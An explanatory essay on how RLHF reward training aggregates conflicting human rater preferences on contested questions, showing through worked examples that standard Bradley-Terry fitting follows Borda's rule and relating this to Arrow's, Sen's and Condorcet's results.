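# Whose preferences set the range of acceptable AI answers: social choice and rater feedback on contested questions

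## How rater judgments come to decide which answers a model gives

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, acquire most of their abilities by learning to predict the next word in very large collections of text. At that stage, a model can continue a passage but will not reliably answer a question. Developers therefore train it further, partly by having people compare two or more answers to the same prompt and pick the one they think is better. The developers then adjust the model to give more answers of the preferred kind. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The people who compare the answers are called raters, though papers also call them annotators or labellers.

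Raters agree on many comparisons, and almost all of them prefer a correct sum to a wrong one. But people also ask chatbots about abortion, immigration and religion, and raters disagree about those answers for much the same reasons that voters do. The developer still ends up with one model, so some procedure in training has to combine the conflicting judgments into a single pattern of behaviour. Such procedures are the subject of social choice theory, the mathematical study of how individual preferences combine into a collective decision. The modern form of the theory dates from the 1950s, but researchers have applied it to language models only in the last few years.

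### Error, disagreement and having no opinion

Suppose raters compare two answers about when the Berlin Wall fell, one giving 1989 and the other 1991. If a tenth of them pick 1991, they have misremembered or clicked the wrong button, and adding raters makes the right answer easier to identify. If the question is instead whether a country should bring back the death penalty, adding raters measures the split more precisely but does not reveal a correct answer. A question is contested, in this sense, when informed people disagree about it because their values differ. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, distinguish annotation error, which comes from carelessness, misread instructions or a faulty interface, from what they call human label variation, which better instructions cannot remove and, in their view, should not.

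*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets of 10,000 and 12,000 answer pairs, each pair judged by several people. Raters diverged on 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. The researchers read samples of these cases and sorted them by cause, allowing more than one cause per case. Mistakes in the answers played a part in only 14% and 24% of the sampled cases. But much of the rest had little to do with morality or politics. Raters disagreed about how long an answer should be (38% and 44%), how to format it, or what a vague prompt meant. Disagreements closer to values arose mainly over refusals, such as whether a model should help design a video game about overthrowing the US government. A split between raters is therefore weak evidence on its own that a question is contested.

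Some raters may also have no view at all. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites the political scientist Philip Converse's 1964 finding that many people who answered the same political question twice, months apart, gave close to random answers. Later researchers call such answers non-attitudes. When Ghafouri and colleagues dropped the least consistent raters from existing data, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Dropping raters also changes who remains, so some of those flips may have come from removing real opinions rather than noise. Before asking how to combine ratings fairly, a developer needs some reason to think that the ratings reflect real opinions.

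### From a comparison to a trained model

The standard method dates from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. The method starts with a model that has already learned to follow instructions from example answers. The model produces several candidate answers to each prompt, and a rater chooses between them, usually two at a time. When raters rank a longer list, developers commonly split the ranking into pairs. Some interfaces also ask how much better the chosen answer is, on a scale of five or eight points, but developers have tended to reduce this to "A beat B" before training, as Lambert (2025) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. For InstructGPT, 40 contractors compared answers to about 33,000 prompts.

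Nobody can rate every answer that a model might ever give, so developers next train a reward model. This is a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, the score. To get from comparisons to scores they need an assumption about how the two are related, and the usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model:

Pr(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))]

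Here Pr(A over B) is the probability that a rater picks answer A over answer B, r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, and exp is the exponential function. The probability depends only on the gap between the scores, r(A) − r(B). If the gap is zero, the rater is equally likely to pick either answer. If it is 1, the rater picks A 73% of the time, and if it is 3, 95% of the time. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the sum of −log Pr(chosen over rejected) over all comparisons.

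In the last step the language model answers a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning shifts the language model towards answers that score higher. The scores are only a stand-in for what raters think, and a model that pursues them without restraint will drift into text that scores well and reads badly. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, write the goal in this form:

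maximise over π: the average over prompts x of { the average of r(x, y) over answers y from π − (1/β) · KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_base(·|x)) }

The symbol π stands for the model in training, viewed as a set of probabilities over possible answers y to a prompt x, and π_base is the starting model. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the probabilities have moved: it is the average, over the answers the new model gives, of the logarithm of new probability divided by old. It is zero if nothing has changed. The number β sets how strongly training optimises against the reward. A large β makes drift cheap. (Lambert's textbook puts β in front of the penalty, so there a large β means the opposite.)

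If training reached the exact optimum of this goal, the result would have a simple form:

new probability of y = starting probability of y × exp(β · r(x, y)) ÷ a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1

If the starting model gives two answers equally often and 60% of raters prefer the first, the Bradley-Terry gap between the answers is log(0.6/0.4), about 0.41. With β at 1, the trained model gives the first answer 60% of the time, the same share as among the raters. With β at 5 it does so 88% of the time, and with β at 10 about 98%. A large β, which the raters don't choose, can therefore turn a modest majority among them into near-uniform behaviour in the model.

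Training methods have changed since 2022. Lambert describes RLHF as one of several stages in current training, alongside reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Some developers use direct preference optimisation, which solves the same optimisation problem but adjusts the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. AI judges now supply many comparisons too, though the leading laboratories do not publish the proportion. Using an AI judge does not remove the disagreement, because people still have to decide what the judge should favour.

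### One score for people who disagree

The Bradley-Terry formula has a score for each answer but no term for the individual rater, so it models disagreement between raters as chance. Halpern and colleagues describe this as treating conflicting preferences as "noisy observations of a common ground truth". This is a sensible approach to the Berlin Wall question.

On the death penalty, raters fall into two camps rather than varying around a middle value, and most would make the same choice if asked again. The fitting procedure still gives each answer a score, but that score no longer estimates anything the raters have in common. It combines their conflicting preferences by a rule fixed in advance, and in that sense it is a collective decision.

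Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on their two datasets to test whether the gap between two answers' scores is smaller when raters are divided. The gaps on divided pairs looked much like the gaps on pairs where raters agreed, even when the training data kept every individual judgment instead of only the majority's. In early experiments for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), reward models trained on a mixture of opposite preferences tended to pick up irrelevant cues such as text format, so the developers took steps to keep conflicting preferences out of the data. This makes for a cleaner reward model, but it also means that somebody chose which of the conflicting preferences to keep.

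### The choices that settle the outcome

In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) break the process into questions that social choice theorists would recognise. Four choices mostly determine the result: who rates, which answers they see, what feedback they may give, and how the developer combines that feedback.

The raters are often whichever contractors a data company can supply. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their method aligned the model with "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their own raters and researchers, and not with human values in general. The rater pool is the group of people whose judgments a developer collects, together with the weight given to each part of that group.

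The candidate answers matter because a rater can only choose among them. An answer can win a comparison by looking better than the alternative, even if it is bad or wrong.

The feedback raters can give ranges from a single click to a written critique. A ranking orders the candidate answers from best to worst, and a comparison of two answers gives only the order of those two. Neither records intensity of preference, which is how much better the rater finds one answer than another. When comparing answers A and B, a rater who slightly prefers A and a rater who finds B offensive both click on A.

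An aggregation rule combines many people's judgments into one ranking, one answer, a lottery over answers, or a set of answers. The most familiar ingredient of such rules is the pairwise majority, where more than half of the raters prefer one answer to another. Sensible rules can give different results from the same judgments. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three alternatives in which three well-known voting methods produce three different winners. Arrow proved in 1951 that no method of combining rankings meets a short list of reasonable-looking conditions.

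Results about voting need some adapting before they apply to training a model, however, because training differs from an election. Dai and Fleisig (2024) point out in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* that an election has a fixed list of candidates, and that social choice theory often assumes every voter ranks them all. In training, the possible answers are endless, each rater sees a tiny fraction of them, and the result is a scoring function that must also work on answers no rater has seen. Dai and Fleisig argue that research on RLHF has concentrated almost entirely on extending judgments to new answers and has neglected combining different raters' judgments.

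### Three answers to a policy question

A small example shows how the rules differ. A user asks whether the country should adopt a disputed policy, and the starting model offers three candidate answers. P argues for the policy, S surveys both sides, and Q argues against it. One hundred raters rank them as follows.

| Number of raters | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | P | S | Q |
| 30 | S | Q | P |
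| 10 | Q | S | P |

Counting how many raters place one answer above another gives the pairwise results.

| Comparison | Prefer the first answer | Prefer the second answer |
|---|---|---|
| P against S | 60 | 40 |
| P against Q | 60 | 40 |
| S against Q | 90 | 10 |

No set of three scores can reproduce this table under the Bradley-Terry formula. The 60–40 result puts P about 0.41 above S, and the 90–10 result puts S about 2.20 above Q. P should therefore score about 2.60 above Q and beat it 93 to 7, but the raters split 60 to 40 on that pair. The three results would be consistent, apart from sampling error, if all the raters shared the same underlying scores and differed only by chance. They are inconsistent because the raters belong to camps, and a reward model that gives each answer one score must get at least one of the three comparisons wrong.

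The table also leaves out how strongly raters hold their preferences and how each rater ranks all three answers. It would look the same if the 60 supporters of P barely preferred it to S while the other 40 found P outrageous. It would also look the same for a different hundred raters, of whom 50 rank the answers P, S, Q; 10 rank them P, Q, S; and 40 rank them S, Q, P. Nobody in that second group puts Q first. A developer who pools the comparisons without recording who made them cannot tell the two groups apart.

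### Two senses of "permitted range"

Whether a model may give answer Q is ambiguous. In one sense, the permitted range is what the trained model will say in practice, which depends on the scores, β and the starting model. By the formula above, any answer the starting model sometimes gives keeps a probability above zero, though a large β can make it so rare that no user will see it. An answer the starting model never gives stays excluded, however raters would have judged it.

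In the other sense, the permitted range is the set of answers that a rule declares acceptable. This set can differ from the answers the model gives, since a rule may accept both P and S while the model gives only one. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the date of Malaysia's independence. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957 and joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia in 1963. Either year can be a fair answer, depending on which history the speaker has in mind, but training towards a single best answer keeps only one.

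To see how common such cases are, Chua and colleagues had 20 Malaysian participants mark answers as acceptable or not, with three participants judging three answers to each of 107 prompts. On 79% of the prompts, at least two answers were each accepted by two or more participants. But participants accepted 65% of the answers overall, and if they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of the prompts would have met the same standard. The count therefore shows that people readily accept more than one answer when the form allows it, but not that the additional answers reflect distinct local or historical points of view. Evidence for that claim has to come from the reasons participants wrote down.

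## The voting rule that standard reward training applies

No three scores can reproduce how the hundred raters split over P, S and Q, so any reward model fitted to their choices will have some error. If every answer can take any score, the fitted model puts the answers in the same order as the Borda rule, a voting method proposed by the French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda in the eighteenth century. The rule takes the share of raters who prefer an answer to each of the others, and ranks the answers by the average of those shares. Elections usually produce the same order with points. With three candidates, a voter gives two points to the first choice, one to the second and none to the last.

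### Why the fitted scores follow Borda's order

Halpern and colleagues prove the result for an idealised case. There is one prompt, the developer knows exactly what share of raters prefers each answer to each other answer, and any answer's score can change without affecting the rest. Write Pr(y over z) for the share of raters who prefer answer y to answer z. Write σ(t) for 1/[1 + exp(−t)], the Bradley-Terry formula that turns a score gap t into a predicted share. With y and z drawn independently from the pool of candidate answers, training minimises this loss:

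L(r) = − average over y and z of { Pr(y over z) · log σ(r(y) − r(z)) }

Now change the score of a single answer y. Each rival z contributes two terms to the loss, one for the raters who prefer y and one for the raters who prefer z:

− Pr(y over z) · log σ(t) − [1 − Pr(y over z)] · log σ(−t), where t = r(y) − r(z)

The slope of log σ(t) is 1 − σ(t), and the slope of log σ(−t) is −σ(t). The derivative of the two terms together is therefore σ(t) − Pr(y over z), which is the predicted share minus the actual share. Where the loss is lowest, these differences average to zero over all the rivals:

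average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average over z of Pr(y over z) = Borda(y)

Let f(t) be the average over z of σ(t − r(z)). By the equation above, Borda(y) = f(r(y)) for every answer y. Because σ is always increasing, f is too, so one answer has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

The scores can be wrong about every pair, as long as the errors cancel for each answer. With the best-fitting scores in the example, S scores about 0.15 higher than P, and P scores about 1.03 higher than Q.

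| Comparison | How the raters split | What the fitted scores predict |
|---|---|---|
| P against S | 60–40 | 46–54 |
| P against Q | 60–40 | 74–26 |
| S against Q | 90–10 | 76–24 |

Each prediction misses by about 14 points, and the prediction for P against S has the wrong winner.

Ernst Zermelo published the equation in 1929, in a paper on scoring tournaments, and Bradley and Terry (1952) and Ford (1957) rediscovered it. All of them assumed that the Bradley-Terry formula correctly described the contests. Anderson and colleagues stated the link to Borda's rule in nearly its present form in 2009. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) applied it to RLHF in *Distributional Preference Learning*, adding a small penalty on large scores to guarantee that a best set of scores exists. An and Du (2026) conclude in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that developers who meant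 to stay neutral about how to weigh people's preferences have adopted a particular voting rule anyway.

### A majority favourite that loses

P gets 0.6 against S and 0.6 against Q, for a total of 1.2. S gets 0.4 against P and 0.9 against Q, for a total of 1.3. Q gets 0.4 against P and 0.1 against S, for a total of 0.5. Halving the totals to get averages doesn't change the order. S therefore earns the highest reward, although 60 of the 100 raters rank P first. P is also the Condorcet winner, the answer that a majority prefers to each other candidate.

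S leads because Q is one of the options. Nearly everyone prefers S to Q, which raises S's average. If the developer never shows Q to the raters, only the comparison between P and S remains, and P wins it 60–40, even though no rater has changed their mind about P or S.

Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, checked that this happens in actual training. They trained a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, to name a favourite colour, using 2,048 comparisons from a simulated population. Two fifths ranked red over green over blue, and three fifths ranked blue over red over green. Per five people, red gets 7 pairwise wins, blue 6 and green 2. After RLHF the model answered "red" with a probability close to 1, even though 60% of the population ranked blue first. When the researchers removed green from the data and trained again, the model switched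 to blue. One prompt with one-word answers is much simpler than what a chatbot handles, but the experiment shows that the theorem's prediction held for a real neural network trained on a finite sample.

Developers can change the voting rule by changing only the training data. Suppose several raters judge each pair and the developer records only the majority's choice. The 60–40 and 90–10 splits both become 100–0. By the same proof, the reward model then ranks answers by how many majority contests they win, which is Copeland's rule. P wins two contests, S one and Q none, so P comes first. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent systems flatten their data this way and treat the size of the split as noise. Whether "standard" training follows Borda or Copeland can therefore depend on a data-cleaning step that few people would consider a political choice.

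Majority labels have their own drawback, because a 51–49 split then counts as much as a 99–1 split. When the majorities form a consistent ranking, as they do here, the loss keeps falling as the scores move further apart, so the gaps keep growing unless training penalizes large scores or stops early.

### Compromise or blandness

S is a defensible winner because no rater puts it last, whereas 40 put P last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda rule as favouring broadly acceptable answers over those with a narrower but more committed majority, and many people would want a chatbot to do the same on a disputed policy. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that if raters' opinions vary around the average in the same random pattern for every answer, the fitted scores rank answers by average satisfaction. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* finds that RLHF can come close to the best achievable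 average usefulness when the training comparisons come from the same distribution as the starting model's answers.

Critics of the rule reply that an answer can be acceptable to everyone because it says very little, and can then outscore a clear answer that some raters love and others dislike. Maura-Rivero and colleagues also object on democratic grounds, arguing that if a majority puts one answer first, the model should give that answer.

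The dependence on Q seems the more serious problem, because it also undercuts the case for compromise. S won because the candidates happened to include an answer that 90 raters liked less than S. A different sample of candidates, or several near-duplicates of one of them, can change the winner even if no rater's opinion changes. A developer who wants balanced answers on contested questions therefore cannot be sure that the Borda rule will keep choosing them.

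It also gives raters a reason to misreport, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. P's supporters can lower S's total by falsely claiming to prefer Q to S. If 11 of the 60 do so, the total for S drops from 1.30 to 1.19 and P wins with 1.20. They would need a fair idea of how everyone else was voting, which contractors who see scattered pairs rarely have, though organised users who click on feedback buttons might.

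### One rater per comparison

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, prove that under realistic conditions standard training does give the top score to the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. The proof assumes that exactly one rater judges each pair, so the recorded share for a pair is always 1 or 0, never a fraction such as 0.6. An answer's Borda score is then its number of recorded wins, so Borda and Copeland rank the answers in the same order. The result is consistent with the Borda theorem, despite seeming to contradict it, because the theorem is applied here to a special kind of data.

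However, this result applies to the winner in the recorded comparisons. Suppose a developer independently draws one rater at random for each of the three pairs in the example. P wins both its comparisons 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6), and S wins both of its own equally often (0.4 × 0.9). Q does so 4% of the time, and in the remaining 24% of cases each answer wins once. Training will reward the recorded winner when there is one, but that winner is as likely to be S as P.

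A reward model is useful because it treats similar prompts alike. If a hundred users ask almost the same question and a different rater judges each version, a model that scores the versions alike has to fit the pooled split, just as if a hundred raters had judged one prompt. This restores the 60–40 and 90–10 shares and the Borda order that follows from them. The single-rater theorem therefore probably has little bearing on the most common contested questions, though it may describe rare prompts well.

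Xiao and colleagues call the consistency "largely incidental", a by-product of the expense of hiring more raters. When several raters judge each pair, Xiao and colleagues recommend taking the majority's choice before training. They call this method Copeland RLHF.

### When one set of weights has to score every answer

The Borda theorem applies when each answer's score can be set independently of the others. This condition fails for a working reward model, which has to score answers that nobody has rated. It computes scores from features of the text, so changing its parameters to raise one answer's score will usually change many others.

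When each answer's score can be set freely, an answer that every rater ranks above another also gets a higher Borda score. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that this guarantee fails when the reward must be linear, meaning a weighted sum of fixed features. The theorem covers the Bradley-Terry loss and a wide family of other convex losses. For each loss, there is a set of answers and a population of raters for which the best-fitting linear reward reverses a preference that every rater shares.

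A version of their construction with numbers filled in shows how. Six answers have two features each.

| Answer | Features | Answer | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | (2, 1) | a′ | (1.99, 1) |
| b | (1, 1) | b′ | (0.99, 1) |
| c | (0, 0) | c′ | (−0.01, 0.005) |

Sixty raters rank the six answers a, a′, b, b′, c′, c. The other forty rank them c′, c, b′, b, a′, a. The two groups disagree on every pair except c and c′, where all hundred raters prefer c′. The Bradley-Terry fit gives the first feature a weight of about 0.27 and the second a weight close to zero. c therefore scores 0 and c′ scores about −0.003, so the reward model ranks c above c′.

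Twelve of the fifteen pairs compare answers with different letters, whose features differ by a lot. Raters split 60–40 on each of these pairs, and the fit can match those splits fairly well by spacing the a, b and c groups evenly along the first feature. The answers c and c′ have almost identical features, so any moderate weights predict a roughly even split between them, and ranking them in the wrong order adds almost nothing to the loss. Weights of 1 and 4 would reproduce the whole ranking of the sixty-rater camp, including c′ over c, but they put b much closer to a than to c, which fits the 60–40 splits badly at any scale. The procedure therefore ranks c above c′, even though every rater prefers c′, because this lets it fit the pairs that raters disagree on more accurately.

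Switching to majority labels does not solve the problem. Ge and colleagues prove that every linear rule based only on which side has the majority must sometimes reverse a unanimous preference, because such a rule treats a 51–49 split the same as 100–0. They propose a rule called leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality. It counts how many majority contests each answer wins, then considers only the rankings that some linear reward can produce and that respect every unanimous preference (Pareto optimality). From the answers that can go first in such a ranking, it picks the one with the most wins, then fills each later place in turn in the same way. A small linear programme can check each placement.

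This rule respects unanimity. It also returns the majority ranking whenever one exists and a linear reward can express it, ranks a majority's first choice at the top, and never demotes a winner because a rater has moved it up. Ge and colleagues present it as a theoretical benchmark and did not aim to outperform existing training. Applying it requires knowing which side has the majority on each pair and which preferences are unanimous. A developer with only a few clicks from each rater could only estimate both.

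Large reward models are far more flexible than a weighted sum of fixed features, but Halpern and colleagues report that Hollender and Kraiczy showed in 2026 that the problem extends to richer families of reward functions. They also found that a suitable reweighting of the Bradley-Terry loss can secure both unanimity and agreement with consistent majorities, according to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026). Weights could help in the six-answer case because extra weight on the comparison of c with c′ would increase the loss from reversing it.

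Dong and colleagues study how a reward model's flexibility affects its avoidable error, which they split into two parts. The first arises because the model's features cannot tell some answers apart, and it shrinks as the features become richer. The second arises because no single set of scores fits the raters' combined preferences. It tends to grow with richer features, because a model that can tell more answers apart has more conflicting comparisons to fit. In tests on synthetic data and three real collections of preferences (about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers), the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. A more powerful reward model will make fewer mistakes of the kind Ge and colleagues describe, but it still has to give P, S and Q one score each.

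### Detecting disagreement that the scores hide

Siththaranjan and colleagues call the underlying problem hidden context, meaning anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't given to the reward model as input. In their example, a chatbot advises on college admissions, and the hidden context is the income of the person giving feedback. Most users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on their feedback teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less, which hurts the few users who badly need to know about it.

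Their remedy, distributional preference learning, is to have the reward model predict a range of scores for each answer where a standard model predicts one number. In the simpler version each answer A has a mean m(A) and a spread s(A), and the predicted share of raters who prefer A to B is

Φ( [m(A) − m(B)] / √[s(A)² + s(B)²] )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An answer that raters see very differently gets a large spread, and more data will not make it shrink.

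This version fits the running example much better. If P has a mean of 3 and a spread of 10, S a mean of 1, Q a mean of 0, and both S and Q a spread of 0.55, the predicted splits are 58–42, 62–38 and 90–10, close to the real 60–40, 60–40 and 90–10. P's huge spread shows that it is the polarising answer. The developer must still choose between P, which has the highest mean, and S, which is much safer.

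Siththaranjan and colleagues measure hidden disagreement across a whole dataset with r², the variance of the answers' mean scores divided by the sum of that variance and the average squared spread. A value near 1 means that the text of the answers explains nearly all the variation in scores, and a low value means that much of the variation comes from unseen factors. They tested r² on a public dataset in which raters judged half the comparisons for helpfulness and half for harmlessness, and they did not give the model these labels. With the mean-and-spread version of the model, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness half and 0.77 on the harmlessness half, but 0.53 on the two combined.

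The researchers then used the spread to make the reward model cautious by scoring each answer near the bottom of its predicted range. They tested this on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A standard reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25% of the time. A cautious model did so 13% of the time, but its accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons was about two points lower.

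The test is encouraging, but its hidden variable was a pair of different instructions, a cleaner division than a moral dispute among people following the same instructions. A large spread does not show who disagrees or why, and careless clicking could also produce one. Still, Zhang and colleagues found that the gaps between ordinary scores barely indicate when raters are divided, so even a rough warning would be an improvement.

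### How optimisation widens a narrow lead

The Borda rule determines the order of the answers, and β, the strength of optimisation, determines how strongly the trained model favours the higher-ranked ones. If the starting model gives two answers equally often, the trained model's odds of giving the first are the raters' odds of preferring it, raised to the power β. The model therefore matches the raters' split at β = 1, but the 60–40 split became 88–12 at β = 5 and 98–2 at β = 10. The table gives the percentages for P, S and Q, computed from the fitted scores and a starting model that gives each answer equally often.

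| β | S | P | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46 | 40 | 14 |
| 5 | 67 | 32 | under 1 |
| 10 | 81 | 19 | under 1 |

At β = 10, the model gives the first choice of 60 raters about a fifth of the time and has almost stopped giving Q, the first choice of 10 raters.

Xiao and colleagues consider the β = 1 outcome for two answers a reasonable standard of fairness. If three voters prefer one answer and two prefer the other, they argue, a model that gives only the majority's answer ignores the other two entirely. But keeping β low leaves the model closer to its starting point, which the raters did not choose. If the starting model gives the raters' preferred answer only 10% of the time, training at β = 1 on a 60–40 preference raises that to just 14%.

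Researchers call this narrowing "preference collapse". Halpern and colleagues cite several studies in which further training amplified majority views and made models' answers less varied. They note that this can happen even when the reward supports a broader range of answers. In a deployed chatbot, it is hard to tell how much of the narrowing comes from strong optimisation and how much from the raters or the aggregation rule.

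Maura-Rivero and colleagues isolated the effect in another run of their colour experiment. They simulated a population in which each colour was the first choice of exactly a third, and in which majorities preferred red to green, green to blue and blue to red. These preferences favour no colour overall, but the RLHF model still ended up giving one colour every time, green in the run they report. They attribute this to chance variation in training, which gives one colour a slightly higher reward, and to optimisation, which then pushes the model towards always giving that colour.

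Collapse is also hard to undo. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) considers rewards that combine several criteria, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, with fixed weights. It proves that a strongly optimised model concentrates on whatever answer is best under the weights used in training. If a developer or user later wants different weights, and these favour another answer, the model does worse than a system that keeps a range of answers available and chooses among them at the end.

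## What the impossibility theorems show about combining ratings

Standard training can rank S above P because of what raters think of Q, and training on majority labels has other drawbacks. A developer might reasonably look for a rule without these faults. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow listed a few conditions that most people would want a voting rule to meet, and proved that no rule meets them all. Researchers now cite his theorem, along with later ones by Amartya Sen and by Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite, as limits on RLHF. The mathematics is not in dispute, but it is harder to say how much a developer loses by giving up one of the conditions.

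### Arrow's theorem

Arrow studied rules that combine individual rankings of the alternatives into one collective ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) sets out five conditions for such rules, restated here in terms of raters and model answers.

- Unrestricted domain: the rule works whatever rankings the raters hold.
- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking from best to worst, possibly with ties, and never a cycle.
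- Unanimity (also called weak Pareto): if every rater prefers one answer to another, the collective ranking puts it higher.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective order of two answers depends only on how the raters rank those two.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no single rater whose preferences always prevail.

With at least three answers and at least two raters, no rule meets all five.

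The Borda rule fails independence. In the main example, P overtakes S once 11 of P's 60 supporters move Q above S, even though no rater changes their order of P and S.

Pairwise majority voting satisfies independence and unanimity, but it does not always produce a ranking. For example, among a different hundred raters, 35 might rank the answers P, S, Q; 33 might rank them S, Q, P; and 32 might rank them Q, P, S. The last 32 oppose the policy but would rather read an argument for it than a survey they find evasive.

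| Comparison | Prefer the first answer | Prefer the second answer |
|---|---|---|
| P against S | 67 | 33 |
| S against Q | 68 | 32 |
| Q against P | 65 | 35 |

This is a Condorcet cycle, which the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. Whichever answer the model gives, about two thirds of the raters would have preferred one particular other answer.

The same hundred raters show why the problem extends beyond majority voting. Suppose some rule gives the first two groups, 68 raters in all, their way whenever they agree. They all prefer S to Q, so the rule ranks S above Q. If the rule also ranks P above Q, the group of 35 gets its way against everyone else, because only they prefer P to Q. If it does not, Q ranks at least level with P, so S must rank above P as well. The group of 33 then gets its way against everyone else, because only they prefer S to P.

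So a group smaller than the 68 wins a comparison that all the other raters oppose. By independence, it wins that comparison whatever anyone thinks of the third answer, and a further step using unanimity extends its power to every pair of answers. We can start with all hundred raters, who get their way by unanimity, and keep splitting the winning group until only one rater, the dictator, is left.

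A reward model trained on the cycle still produces a ranking, because it gives each answer a single score. The Borda totals are 1.02 for P, 1.01 for S and 0.97 for Q, so the fitted scores are almost equal and predict a split within two points of 50–50 in each contest. The real splits are all 65–35 or wider. A developer who looked only at the scores would think that raters hardly cared which answer they got.

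### Sen's theorem

*The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (Sen, 1970) proves an impossibility result without assuming independence. Sen starts from the complaint that majority decisions can be illiberal. If you want pink walls at home, it should not matter that most people would like them white. He asks for a rule that works for all rankings, never chooses an option when everyone prefers another available one, and gives at least two people each the final say over some pair of options that concerns only that person. He calls the last condition minimal liberalism. No rule can meet all three requirements, even if it only has to pick an option and not rank them.

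Suppose a chatbot serves a devout community and a secular one, and the developer must decide whether to give frank answers about contraception to only the devout community, only the secular one, or neither.

| Community | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devout | Neither | Devout only | Secular only |
| Secular | Devout only | Secular only | Neither |

The devout community would rather receive the answers itself, and ignore them, than have them go to people who will act on them. The secular community thinks its devout neighbours need the information most.

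The choice between "devout only" and "neither" belongs to the devout community, because the secular community gets none of these answers either way. The devout community prefers "neither", which excludes "devout only". By the same reasoning, the secular community may choose "secular only" over "neither", which excludes "neither". But both communities prefer "devout only" to "secular only", so unanimity excludes "secular only", and no option remains.

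The conflict arises because each community cares about what the other reads. If each cared only about its own answers, the developer could respect both rights without overriding anything the two agreed on. But raters on contested questions often care what other people are told, so the example is plausible. Mapping Ignorance reports that the philosopher Hun Chung later proved that the conflict can remain even when each person may describe the same events in their own terms.

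### Mishra's case against universal alignment

In *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, Mishra (2023) applies both theorems to RLHF. Mishra assumes that the raters represent the users, so that any remaining problem comes from the voting rule and not the rater pool. Mishra concludes from Arrow's theorem that no voting rule is uniquely right for training a model democratically. Two companies whose raters had the same preferences could therefore end up with models that behave differently. Mishra also concludes from Sen's theorem that RLHF cannot respect every user's private ethical preferences, and that "universal AI alignment using RLHF is impossible".

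Two policy proposals follow from the theorems. The first is that developers should publish their voting rule in the model card, the document describing a model, so that auditors can compare systems. Ideally, all developers would agree on one rule. The second is that they should build models for particular groups and tasks instead of one model for everyone.

The first proposal is sound, and it does not depend on Arrow's theorem. With the same hundred raters, the Borda rule picks S and Copeland's rule picks P, which is enough reason to want to know which rule a developer used.

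The argument from Sen is weaker. In Mishra's illustration, two raters judge three statements about a political party. One ranks them neutral, "fascist", "not fascist", and the other ranks them "not fascist", neutral, "fascist". Mishra lets the first rater decide between neutral and "fascist", and the second between "not fascist" and neutral. The result is "not fascist" first, neutral second and "fascist" last. This ranking is consistent and overrides nothing the raters agree on, so the example contains no paradox. The theorem still holds, as the contraception case shows.

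Separate models would not avoid the conflict in that case either. If each community controls its own chatbot, the devout one switches frank answers off and the secular one switches them on. Only the secular community then gets frank answers, although both communities would prefer that only the devout one got them. Many people would accept this outcome because the shared preference it overrides is about what other people read. But separate models protect rights by giving up unanimity, and each developer still has to combine the judgments of members who disagree.

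### From elections to training

Arrow's theorem still applies to RLHF despite the differences Dai and Fleisig describe between elections and training. A rule that covers an unlimited number of possible answers must still handle any three of them, the smallest number to which the theorem applies. A rule that sees only a few comparisons from each rater has less information than one that sees full rankings, and Arrow proved that even full rankings are not enough to meet all his conditions.

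Developers need to score new answers, which leads them to assume that preferences follow a pattern, and this assumption could help in principle. Dai and Fleisig model each rater as giving personal weights to shared features of the text. But with only two features, different weights can still produce all six rankings of three answers, unless the three lie on a straight line when plotted by those features.

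The differences do affect which conditions are worth asking for. Dai and Fleisig restate unanimity with a margin, so that if everyone in the population, including people the developer never consulted, prefers one answer to another by more than a set amount, its score should be higher by more than that amount. They see no clear counterpart to the condition that a majority's first choice must win, since training produces scores rather than a single winner. Their restatement of Condorcet's condition compares average strength of preference, which is reasonable but is no longer majority rule, because 40 raters with strong views could outweigh 60 with mild ones.

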